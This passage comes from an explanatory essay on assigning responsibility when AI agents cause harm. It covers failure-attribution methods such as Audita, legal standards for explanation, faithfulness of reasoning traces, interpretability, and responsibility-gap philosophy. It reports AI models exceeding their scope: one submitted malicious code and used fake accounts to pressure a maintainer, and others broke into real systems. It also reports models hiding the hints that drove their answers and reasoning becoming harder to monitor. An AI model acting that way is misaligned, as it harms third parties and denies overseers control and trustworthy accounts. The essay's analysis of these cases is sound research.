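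*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list suspicious steps and graph which steps depended on which. It then estimates how correcting each suspicious step would have changed the result. In one failure, an agent returned an incomplete description of a programming language, a second passed it on, and a third made up an answer. DCFA selected the made-up answer because it estimated that correcting it would have helped most. Averaged over six models, DCFA's accuracy at identifying the faulty step was higher than the strongest earlier method's by about 12.5 percentage points on automatically generated systems and 4 on hand-built ones, whose logs are about six times as long.

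In DCFA, however, a language model predicts what would have happened with the corrections, without the system being rerun. Wang and colleagues intend DCFA as a diagnostic aid, not as a mechanism for judgment or accountability.

Other methods rerun the system. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a step counts as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns the failure into a success. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes drawing a new version of a step from the same model and measuring how the chances of each outcome change. Like the but-for test, changing one step at a time misses two errors that were each enough to cause the failure, so *Causal Agent Replay* adds a way to estimate how steps interact.

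### Audita: signed messages, graded causes and replay

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine secure records with the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. They designed their system for robots and AI agents that send each other commands. It works in five stages:

1. **Signed messages.** Every message names its author, the earlier messages it acts on and the effect it is meant to have. The author signs it, and a recorder adds it to an append-only log.
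2. **A declared outcome.** The operator defines the harm as something that the records can show to be true or false, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person.
3. **A production check.** Audita drops any message whose intended effect never occurred or never contributed to the harm. This removes pre-empted causes such as the late cat.
4. **Graded causes.** Audita searches the remaining messages for the smallest sets that meet the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Its grade for each set is 1 divided by the number of variables changed and held fixed. Each party gets the highest grade of any set that includes one of its messages.
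5. **Replay.** Audita reruns the events without the suspected cause and reports it only if the risk of harm falls by an agreed margin.

A failure to act also gets a variable, but only if someone had registered a duty to act. If a supervisor had to stop a robot whenever a person came near, the failure to send the stop command can be a cause. In the vase example, a rule that the owner shuts the window would make the owner's failure to shut it a possible cause, but not the plumber's.

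The final report covers duty, breach, causation and harm, the four elements of negligence. Audita labels a party culpable only if it breached a duty and helped to cause the harm. A party can be a software agent or a person, so labeling a planning agent culpable doesn't settle which company or person must answer for it.

Du and Chen work through an accident in which two planning agents each propose the same unsafe plan. A dispatcher turns the plans into one command, citing both, and a robot carries it out. Removing only one plan would not prevent the accident, but removing both would, so each planner has a degree of 1/2. The dispatcher and the robot each have a degree of 1, because the accident could not have happened without them, but Audita marks them as conduits that only passed on someone else's mistake. A higher degree therefore does not mean more guilt.

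If the dispatcher had cited only one plan, the planner who wrote it would have a degree of 1 and the other planner a degree of 0, even if both plans had the same text. Du and Chen prove that, in models where extra messages or omissions can only make harm more likely, Audita identifies the same causes as NESS.

### How well Audita performed

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. One model planned, three solved the problem, one combined their answers and one checked the result. They planted errors and compared each method's degrees of responsibility with the true ones. The gap, which they call responsibility error, was 0.589 for a language model acting as judge and 0.159 for Audita.

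| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average each party's contribution over different combinations | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without the correct answers | 0.159 |

Without information about each agent's duties, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time, so its advantage over that method came from using those duties. The true degrees also took duties into account, so the test favored methods that define fault as Audita does. Shapley values had a lower error than Audita on the weakest of the three models tested (0.041 against 0.111).

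In 138 of the 145 mathematics failures, a solver and the agent that combined the answers were joint causes, so naming only one of them would have been wrong. The combining agent counted as a cause because it had a duty that, if carried out, would have prevented the failure.

Du and Chen simulated factory accidents with known causes, including 300 that no party had caused. Audita attributed none of these to a party. The language-model judges attributed the accident to a party in every run, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none". That is a serious flaw in a method for investigating accidents, but the judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, and stronger models may do better.

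Audita made no errors on the other simulated accidents either. These are a cleaner test than real accidents because each was built with a definite causal structure. Du and Chen based the structures on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of those records contained two causes that were each sufficient on its own, so they took that case from legal and philosophical writing. When several failures combined in the records, each was necessary, so the but-for test would have found them all.

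### Who sets the duties

When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the standard of duties, the finding on culpability reversed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict must always come with the standard used to reach it. A manufacturer that writes the standard for its own robots could clear them through its choice of duties, without altering the log.

Audita's duties concern only what a party did with the information it had, so a solver that follows every rule and still gets the sum wrong has not breached any of them. Du and Chen prove that when honest mistakes are possible, no standard of this kind can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong answer caused harm.

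Separating breach from causation also protects against one way of framing an innocent agent. Suppose an agent is programmed to issue a dangerous command only after receiving a harmless message from another agent, and to cite that message when it does. The accident would not have happened without the message, so the agent that sent it is a but-for cause. In 600 simulated attacks of this and a related kind, the framed agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time. Audita identified the attacker in every case and never found the framed agent culpable, because that agent had breached no duty.

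Cruder attacks on the record were less successful. Forged messages failed the signature check and had no effect, whereas the same forgeries in an unsigned log caused an innocent party to be blamed in all 450 trials. Deleting messages makes Audita's answer less precise. If someone deletes one of the two unsafe plans, Audita reports the other planner's degree as between 1/2 and 1 and names the author of the missing message.

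### What Audita assumes, and what hosted models allow

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: investigators can replay the system exactly, agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key. Many companies use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers and only partly meet these assumptions.

Exact replay requires the same model weights, software versions and random seeds. Even the number of requests a server handles at once can change the rounding in its calculations, so Du and Chen ran one replay at a time on an otherwise idle machine. A customer of a hosted model controls almost none of these conditions. Audita then replays the events many times with and without the suspected cause and compares how often the harm occurs. It also reports how closely the replayed actions match the original ones.

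These repeated runs can miss real causes. To report a cause at 95% confidence after n runs of each version, the investigator must observe a fall in risk that exceeds the agreed margin by 2√(ln 80 / (2n)). That is about 30 percentage points for 100 runs and 9 for 1,000. With 100 runs, the investigator would usually miss a cause that raised the risk of a wrong payment from 40% to 60%. If the provider has withdrawn the model version, the investigator cannot run the test.

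It is hard to guarantee for any system that all influence passes through the recorded channel. Agents can influence each other through shared files or websites, and the provider of a hosted model can change its standing instructions without sending a message the customer would see. Audita can clear a party only on the evidence it has. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility (0.157 on its scale) but did not shift it to anyone innocent.

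Signing keys work with hosted models because the customer's own software can sign each message. The signature proves which software sent the message, but not which model wrote it. The customer should keep both the key and the log where the agent cannot access them.

Without replay, Audita loses its advantage. On the fixed logs of Who&When, a reduced version found the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while judges using the same language model did so in 41% to 51%. The time needed to search for causes roughly doubles with each extra candidate, rising from 0.92 seconds for eight candidates to 62 seconds for fourteen. Du and Chen have not yet tested Audita on physical robots or on systems in commercial use. Audita does not cover harms that build up gradually and have no clear moment of occurrence.

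The furniture workshop's agent uses a rented model, so an investigator would have to rely on repeated runs. If the payment goes wrong in most runs with the original invoice and in hardly any with a corrected copy, the invoice is very likely a cause. If the invoice was right and the model introduced the wrong number, repeated runs can establish that too, but finding out why requires looking inside the model.

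## Explaining why a model behaved as it did

An investigation into the furniture workshop's lost €4,800 may show that the model wrote the wrong account number. The workshop then knows which component failed, but it will still want to know why.

When a bank's model refuses someone a loan, an explanation of why can give a cause or a justification. One cause may be in the input, such as a missed payment on the applicant's record. Another may be in training, for instance if the bank trained the model on old decisions by staff who distrusted her district. A justification is a reason why a missed payment should count against her. The bank may be able to offer a good justification that played no part in the decision, even if the actual cause was a poor reason to refuse her.

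### What the law asks of people

Courts have always had to judge decisions without looking inside the heads of the people who made them. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, examined what US law demands when it requires someone to explain a decision. The occasions vary a great deal. A judge passing a criminal sentence must give reasons, for example, but nobody can compel a jury to. The content varies much less. The law typically wants to know whether and how certain factors changed the outcome, so a useful explanation answers at least one of these questions:

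- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

People can explain their decisions without anyone tracing signals through their brains, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues concluded that AI systems could usually meet the same standard without anyone examining their internals. An examiner can vary the inputs and watch how the output changes. That conclusion still looks right for a model that scores loan applications, but language models are harder to explain.

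### A refused loan, tested from outside

Suppose the applicant earns €38,000, has been in her job for four years, has missed one payment and lives in the north of the city. The bank's model gives her 35 points, and she needs 40. An examiner who can submit made-up applications changes one entry at a time.

| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | Refused |
| Man instead of woman | 35 | Refused |
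| Five years in the job instead of four | 37 | Refused |
| Income of €43,000 | 40 | Approved |
| No missed payment | 40 | Approved |
| Address in the south of the city | 41 | Approved |

This is the but-for test applied to a model. Her income, her missed payment and her address were each a cause of the refusal, and her sex was not. A statement such as "with an income of €43,000, you would have got the loan" is a counterfactual explanation. A similar statement is true for each of the three causes, and the bank could choose to send her only the one about income.

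The test can also miss discrimination that works through a proxy, a factor that stands in for another. Suppose 60% of applicants from an ethnic minority live in the north, compared with 10% of other applicants. A northern address lowers an applicant's score by 6 points, so it lowers minority applicants' scores by 3.6 points on average and other applicants' scores by 0.6. The examiner can't discover this by changing the applicant's ethnicity, because the form doesn't include it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore argue that the law must let companies collect sensitive information to check for proxies, and must stop them from using it for anything else.

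Some inputs are also hard to change one at a time. To test whether a security system treats men's and women's faces differently, the examiner would need a second face that differs from the first only in gender. The examiner also needs the original input, which is another reason to keep full logs.

### Rerunning a language model

The loan model gives the same application the same score every time, but with a language model, an investigator usually has to compare rates, as Audita does when exact replay is impossible.

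In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. If every run carries the same risk, there is about a one in ten chance that ten reruns would all stay within scope, so an investigator who reran the test three or four times and saw nothing wrong would have learned very little.

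Reruns are most useful when the investigator suspects a particular input. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases where Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. An investigator could repeat those tests in a sealed copy of the environment, using the false description in some runs and a warning that the targets are real in others. If the attacks were much rarer with the warning, the false description would be a cause.

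The misconfiguration need not be the only explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents known by that August to a security failure and to two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The AISI case also suggests causes beyond the misconfiguration, because AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

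None of this works if the model is no longer available. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that investigators from METR, an evaluation organisation, could not query the main model involved.

### Giving every factor a score

Feature-attribution methods give each input a number for how much it contributed to a decision. Two popular ones are LIME and SHAP. LIME approximates the model's behaviour around a single case with a much simpler model. SHAP compares the case with a reference group and divides the difference in the model's score among the inputs.

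The loan model adds up points, so we can calculate its SHAP values by hand. Suppose the bank's applicants earn €45,000 on average, and the 20% who live in the north earn €36,000 on average. Missed payments average 0.4 both among all applicants and among those from the north. The average time in a job is four years in both groups, so we can ignore that factor.

| Factor | Points, compared with all applicants | Points, compared with applicants from the north |
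|---|---|---|
| Income | −7 | +2 |
| Missed payment | −3 | −3 |
| Address | −4.8 | 0 |

Both columns are correct. A bank that expects a complaint about discrimination can use the second to report that her address contributed nothing, even though she would have got the loan with an address in the south.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found room for choice at every step of explaining a prediction. They applied four explanation methods to the same prediction by the same model and got markedly different scores. They also found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in a standard set of German credit data with 20 factors per person. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

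A bank facing a complaint has a reason to pick the most flattering explanation, unlike engineers debugging their own system. Bordt and colleagues advise examiners who can query the model to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model themselves. They also argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision. That seems right about dividing up the points, but the first table still holds, because the southern address changes the decision whichever method the bank prefers.

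Every method discussed so far is limited to the factors in the data. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model that uses age and blood pressure. An explanation might point to the patient's age when the real cause of the disease was smoking, which nobody had recorded.

Attribution scores can still be useful. Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, did fairly well in Du and Chen's tests, but Du and Chen had planted the errors themselves and had no stake in the answer. A bank and its regulator could get some of that neutrality by agreeing on a method and a reference group before anyone complains.

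### The model's own account

A model's reasoning trace may not show what produced its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the hint appeared in its reasoning.

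According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when the models used hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned them in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are public. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models.

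These figures come from different tests than the much lower 2025 ones. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both, rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the rise to more explicit hints, a more generous standard for what counts as an acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model. The figures also depend on the choice of judge. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a keyword search backed up by three other language models.

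| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer hidden in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

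No human labelled the cases to settle which judge was right, so a court could not rely much on a rate that might be 54% or 97% for the same answers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to a sound argument for the professor's answer. The written reasoning could then describe the later steps accurately but leave out the opinion that prompted them. A text can also mention a hint that had no influence. These are fair objections to calling such reasoning dishonest, but an investigator can't learn what changed the outcome from an account that omits the hint responsible.

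Final answers reveal even less than the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A deployer that saves only what the user saw will therefore lose most of this evidence. Even the full reasoning text is best used as a source of leads. If it mentions a factor, the investigator can remove that factor and rerun the model to see whether the output changes. A factor that the text doesn't mention may still have influenced the output.

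The leads may also become scarcer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

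### How training and prompts change the reasons

*Follow the Norm* investigated where a model's stated reasons come from. The researchers made two copies of each of three open-weight models, LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B. They fine-tuned one copy (trained it a little further) on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, and the other on inverted rules that favour self-interest. They gave every version, including the originals, 100 dilemmas. In one type, an assistant in a personnel department learns that an unqualified person got a post through favouritism, and must either process the decision silently or leak it to the person who lost out.

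Two researchers sorted a sample of the answers by the reason given, without knowing which version had produced them. With no special instructions, the original LLaMA cited safety rules in 40% of its answers and moral principles in another 40%. The copy trained on inverted rules gave self-interested reasons, such as protecting a reputation, in 85% of its answers. These percentages are each based on only 20 answers. Pixtral shifted in the same direction, giving self-interested reasons in about 65% of its answers, though many were incoherent. Qwen mostly continued to give moral reasons.

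Instructions in the system prompt could override the model's training. When the prompt stressed honesty and fairness, all the sampled answers from every version of LLaMA cited moral principles. With a prompt that encouraged the opposite, 85% of the original LLaMA's answers contained self-interested reasons, the same share as for the copy trained on inverted rules. An investigator who had only the stated reasons could not tell whether to question the company that fine-tuned the model or the company that wrote the prompt. It would help to check the saved system prompt and rerun the model without it.

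The researchers also looked for a link to the training text, and found that the frequency of certain words in the inverted rules correlated strongly with their frequency in the resulting answers (0.81 to 0.90 across the three models). The comparison between copies is better evidence, because the copies started from the same model and faced the same dilemmas, so the fine-tuning must account for any systematic difference. It is less certain which aspect of the fine-tuning was responsible, because a single language model had written the inverted rules and the accompanying scenarios were 2.3 times as long as the originals. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the effect of the norms from the effect of the style.

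One proposal is to treat a model's stated reasons as testimony that a forum can question, whatever process produced them. This makes sense for detecting that a model has changed. It is riskier for judging a particular decision, because the versions trained on inverted rules gave the most explicit and consistent justifications. A well-argued account of a harmful action is harder to contest, and it may still omit the prompt that led to the action.

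### Reading internal activity

A language model computes many layers of numbers, called activations, as it produces an answer to a question. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these activations that correspond to concepts. When they find one, they can apply the but-for test inside the model by changing the pattern and checking whether the behaviour changes.

In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but when they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would achieve. They traced the drop to patterns in the model associated with detecting harm and with refusing, which together reduced its attention to the correct answer. Turning down a single refusal pattern raised accuracy to 93%.

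That is strong evidence of an internal cause, stronger than any written reasoning could provide. However, the researchers could trigger the effect whenever they liked, and every question had a known answer. They also present the work as preliminary. It is much harder to explain why an agent went wrong once, after reading dozens of documents.

Other tools detect a pattern without showing what it causes. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), reports an internal signal that accompanies cheating on a task and can be used to detect the cheating in real time. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to read out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. An investigator could use such readings to decide where to look, but would still have to change the pattern and rerun the model to show that it affected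 the model's behavior.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. In December 2026, it announced that it had shifted towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey says a full account has proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text is showing promise. Anthropic already bases some monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, where the question is often which parts of the context drove a model's decision. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar shift that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

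Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that single neurons, long thought too tangled to study one by one, can be described concisely and their activity predicted. But these descriptions don't yet explain why a model took a particular action.

For now, reading a model's internal activity can support a finding that other evidence already points to, but it would be a weak basis for a finding on its own. This is partly because users of a hosted model cannot see its activations, so they depend on the provider, which may have an interest in the result. Bordt and colleagues found the same conflict in explanations from a bank. An outside inquiry helps, and AISI published its own investigation of Mythos 5 on the same day as Anthropic's. In the Hugging Face case, Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had read the model's internal activity.

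### Who needs which answer

A court mostly needs the cause in the input, because that connects the harm to someone's conduct. If the applicant's address determined the decision, the court may ask the bank to justify its choice to put addresses on the form. The court needs the cause in training only if someone disputes how the developer built the model, and it can usually do without an account of the activations. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that the reasons for a decision don't matter under strict liability.

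An engineer can use the cause in the input to reproduce the failure. Fixing it may require knowing the cause in training, since deleting the address from the form achieves little if the model can infer the district from where the applicant shops. A justification may settle whether the behavior needs fixing, but it doesn't help the engineer fix it.

The applicant needs a cause she can change or contest. "Earn €5,000 more" gives her a change that would work, provided the bank keeps the same model. Bordt and colleagues compared two kinds of model on the German credit data and found that fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one also worked for the other, even for someone both had refused. To contest the decision, she also needs to know that her address affected it, which an explanation that mentions only her income would hide.

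The bank also owes her a justification, which it has to provide itself. A language model could write her a fluent paragraph about financial risk in the north of the city even if nobody at the bank had considered whether people there should be disadvantaged because of it.

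## Deciding who is morally responsible

Suppose investigators find out exactly how the furniture workshop lost its €4,800. The language model copied the account number from an unrelated email, the software company's scaffolding passed it on unchecked, and the bookkeeper approved the payment. The software company's tests had shown that the model makes this mistake about once in 10,000 invoices.

To decide whether anyone did wrong, we need more than that account of the causes. We also have to judge what each person could have done and what they owed to others. Accepting an error rate of one in 10,000 may be careless, or the rate may be lower than any human bookkeeper's. The bookkeeper's approval was a cause of the loss whether the screen showed the account number or hid it, but what the screen showed affects what the bookkeeper could have done.

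### Control, knowledge and duty

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to show the different meanings of "responsible". As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He claimed that a storm was responsible. Doctors found him sane and so responsible for his actions, and a court found him criminally responsible. Hart distinguished four senses of the word: the duties of a role, causation, liability, and the mental capacity to understand and control one's conduct.

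Porter and colleagues adapt this list to AI. They take the capacity of the people involved for granted and separate moral responsibility from legal liability. They then split moral responsibility into attributability and accountability, following Watson.

| Sense of responsibility | When the bookkeeper has it |
|---|---|
| Causal | The approval was one of the causes of the loss |
| Role | Checking payments is part of the job |
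| Legal liability | The law can make the bookkeeper pay or punish them |
| Moral: attributability | The bookkeeper was a cause, could have refused, and could have foreseen the loss |
| Moral: accountability | All of that is true, and the bookkeeper also fell short of a duty or of ordinary care for others |

The fourth row lists the two conditions most philosophers place on moral responsibility. Under the control condition, the bookkeeper must have had a practical chance not to approve the payment, which someone under duress does not have. Under the knowledge condition, the bookkeeper must not have acted in ignorance and must have been able to foresee the result. If the screen hid the account number, the bookkeeper probably fails this condition, and blaming them for the loss would be unfair.

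Porter and colleagues hold that companies can be morally responsible because a company's moral agency reduces to its members' moral agency. They exclude AI systems because these cannot choose to act otherwise. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would extend responsibility to AI agents where tracing it further is impractical, but an AI agent has no assets with which to repay the workshop.

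### Machines that nobody controls

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines, no person meets the conditions for responsibility. His argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it answers for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers.
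3. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
4. Society is not going to give up such machines.

Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for a growing class of harms. One example is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. No operator gave a command that caused this, and the manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so Matthias regards some errors as unavoidable rather than as defects.

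He thinks there are already harms for which nobody is responsible. If a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He worries that such cases will become common as people rely more on learning machines.

The third premise does not quite fit the workshop's agent. Developers usually fix a language model's weights before they release it, so the model, unlike the lift, does not learn from its users. But the developers cannot predict what it will do with every possible email, and that is enough for the argument.

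### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias found only one of several problems. They distinguish four:

- A **culpability gap** opens when people contribute to a harm but all have a legitimate excuse. For example, an automated car may cause a crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. This is Matthias's gap.
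- A **moral accountability gap** opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other, such as a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- A **public accountability gap** opens when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body because the real discretion has moved to technical experts, often at private companies.
- An **active responsibility gap** opens when the people who build or use a system are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

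The personnel officer who could not explain her rating software's ranking illustrates both accountability gaps, which can arise without machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies and companies created gaps in culpability long before AI, and that AI adds opacity to the problem.

A remedy for one responsibility gap may do nothing for another. A tool that explains diagnoses would help the doctor talk to the patient, but it would not make anyone culpable for a diagnosis that was wrong despite everyone's best efforts. The gaps can also affect each other. If engineers neglect their active responsibility to consider whether their system could hurt people, they do not foresee the harm, but they may be to blame for their ignorance and so unable to use it as an excuse.

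### Is there really a gap?

On one view, someone who controlled an earlier decision that created a risk had enough control to be morally responsible for the resulting harm, even without control over the particular event. The software company knew its agent would get some invoices wrong and released it anyway, though it could not predict which ones. Drunk drivers cannot predict whom they will hit either, and people do not accept that as an excuse.

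Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning, but that this is a different point. It isn't a different point for someone the lift has harmed, if the careless sale exposed them to the harm. However, the reply works only when the earlier decision was wrong. If the company tested the agent thoroughly, warned its customers and achieved a lower error rate than human bookkeepers, releasing the agent was reasonable, and the reply gives no grounds for blaming anyone for the €4,800.

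Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. After a system fails, people can demand explanations, insist on corrections and change how they treat it. On this view, Matthias's mistake is to treat the conditions for responsibility as fixed, so that a new kind of machine can fall outside them. Tigard is right that these responses remain available, and they often prevent the next accident. But an engineer would retrain a faulty model even if nobody were responsible, so a victim may reasonably doubt that retraining amounts to holding someone responsible.

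In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who worry about gaps to say more precisely when they occur and to explain why they would be bad. To make the second challenge, a critic can accept all four of Matthias's premises and deny only that the conclusion is alarming. People already live with storms, illnesses and lost Mars vehicles for which nobody is to blame. If a diagnostic model halved the number of missed cancers, few patients would prefer the old error rate in order to have a doctor to blame.

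Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to care whether anyone is morally responsible. People who expect to escape blame have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and people who are angry but have no legitimate target may blame a scapegoat. The first two reasons are weaker than they look, because a legal duty to pay can encourage care and compensate victims even when nobody is morally at fault. That duty does less for a patient who wants somebody to face them and explain what happened.

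### Answering without being at fault

Some philosophers think that a person can owe that explanation without having done anything wrong. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Trystan Goetze argues that designers are morally entangled with the systems they build and should take responsibility for the harm those systems cause, even when the designers are not to blame. Similarly, a decent parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window apologises and offers to pay, however carefully they supervised the child. Goetze rejects the premise that only those in control of an outcome can be responsible for it.

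Maximilian Kiener rejects the same premise for a different reason. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply his view to a researcher whose AI agent manages her email. The agent handles dozens of messages an hour, so she cannot approve each one. Instead, she sets rules in advance, reviews what the agent did and revises the rules. Suppose her rules are sensible and her reviews careful, but the agent still exposes a colleague's confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen.

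David Shoemaker would say that she has nothing to answer for, because she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened. Kiener replies that although she had no chance to stop this particular leak, she did have a chance to take precautions against leaks in general, which is a way of responding to the reasons against them. She is therefore answerable whether or not she was at fault. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, after criminal offences that require no guilty intention.

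The colleague is entitled to demand an answer from her. She may argue that her rules were adequate, or admit a flaw in them but say she could not reasonably have known about it. She may also deny that the agent caused the leak, or simply apologise. Blame becomes appropriate only if she can offer neither a justification nor an excuse.

This seems the most useful of the replies, because it gives victims someone who owes them an explanation without inventing a culprit. But in Matthias's hard cases there is still nobody to blame. Baum and colleagues also limit their account to a single person supervising one or more agents. They leave out oversight by several people or by an institution, and many accidents involve one or the other.

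### Many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, often nobody comes forward, even though someone is to blame. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, by which she meant stepping forward to answer for a harm one is to blame for. She and others revised these barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022).

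The first barrier is **many hands**. Companies write software in teams, build it from other companies' modules and run it on hardware that may itself fail. Machine learning adds more people, including those who choose the data, define the task, train the model and monitor it after release. Many developers also start from a model that a large company trained for general use. If that model is biased in a particular application, the company may not have stated the model's limits clearly enough, or the developer may have ignored them. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a solvable technical challenge.

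The second is **bugs**, which programmers have long treated as unavoidable natural hazards. The excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because every statistical model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developers can say they expected errors in 6% of cases. But people decided that 94% was accurate enough for doctors to rely on the model, and those people can be asked to defend that decision.

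The third is **the computer as scapegoat**. Calling a system intelligent makes it easier to blame the system. Developers can also blame randomness. For example, training the same model on the same data in a different order can change which tumours it misses. A developer may then blame a missed tumour on chance, even though the developer chose which version to release.

The last barrier is **ownership without liability**. Companies claim strong rights over their software but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what it does. They now cite trade secrets to keep auditors out, and blame users for misunderstanding products with misleading names or interfaces. Cooper and colleagues give Tesla's "AutoPilot" as an example.

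Each of the four barriers can make it look as though Matthias's gap exists when someone did have both control and knowledge. Before accepting that nobody is responsible, a forum should therefore ask who chose the acceptable error rate, who knew the model's limits, and who decided not to disclose them.

### When blame falls on the nearest person

People can also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure that began elsewhere, which protects the company and the reputation of its technology.

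The operator's part in a failure is usually the easiest to see. People notice that a doctor followed a wrong recommendation or a driver failed to brake, but the decisions that made the failure likely happened months earlier in an office. Porter and colleagues add that the operator's job often includes being the last safeguard, which makes it tempting to blame the operator when that safeguard fails.

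They suggest examining the job first. A duty should be clearly stated, suited to the circumstances, achievable with the time and support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. Expecting a driver to take over instantly from an automated car is not achievable. The bookkeeper's duty was also unachievable if the approval screen hid the account number, because even a diligent check would not have revealed the mistake. Blaming the bookkeeper would then be a clear case of a moral crumple zone.

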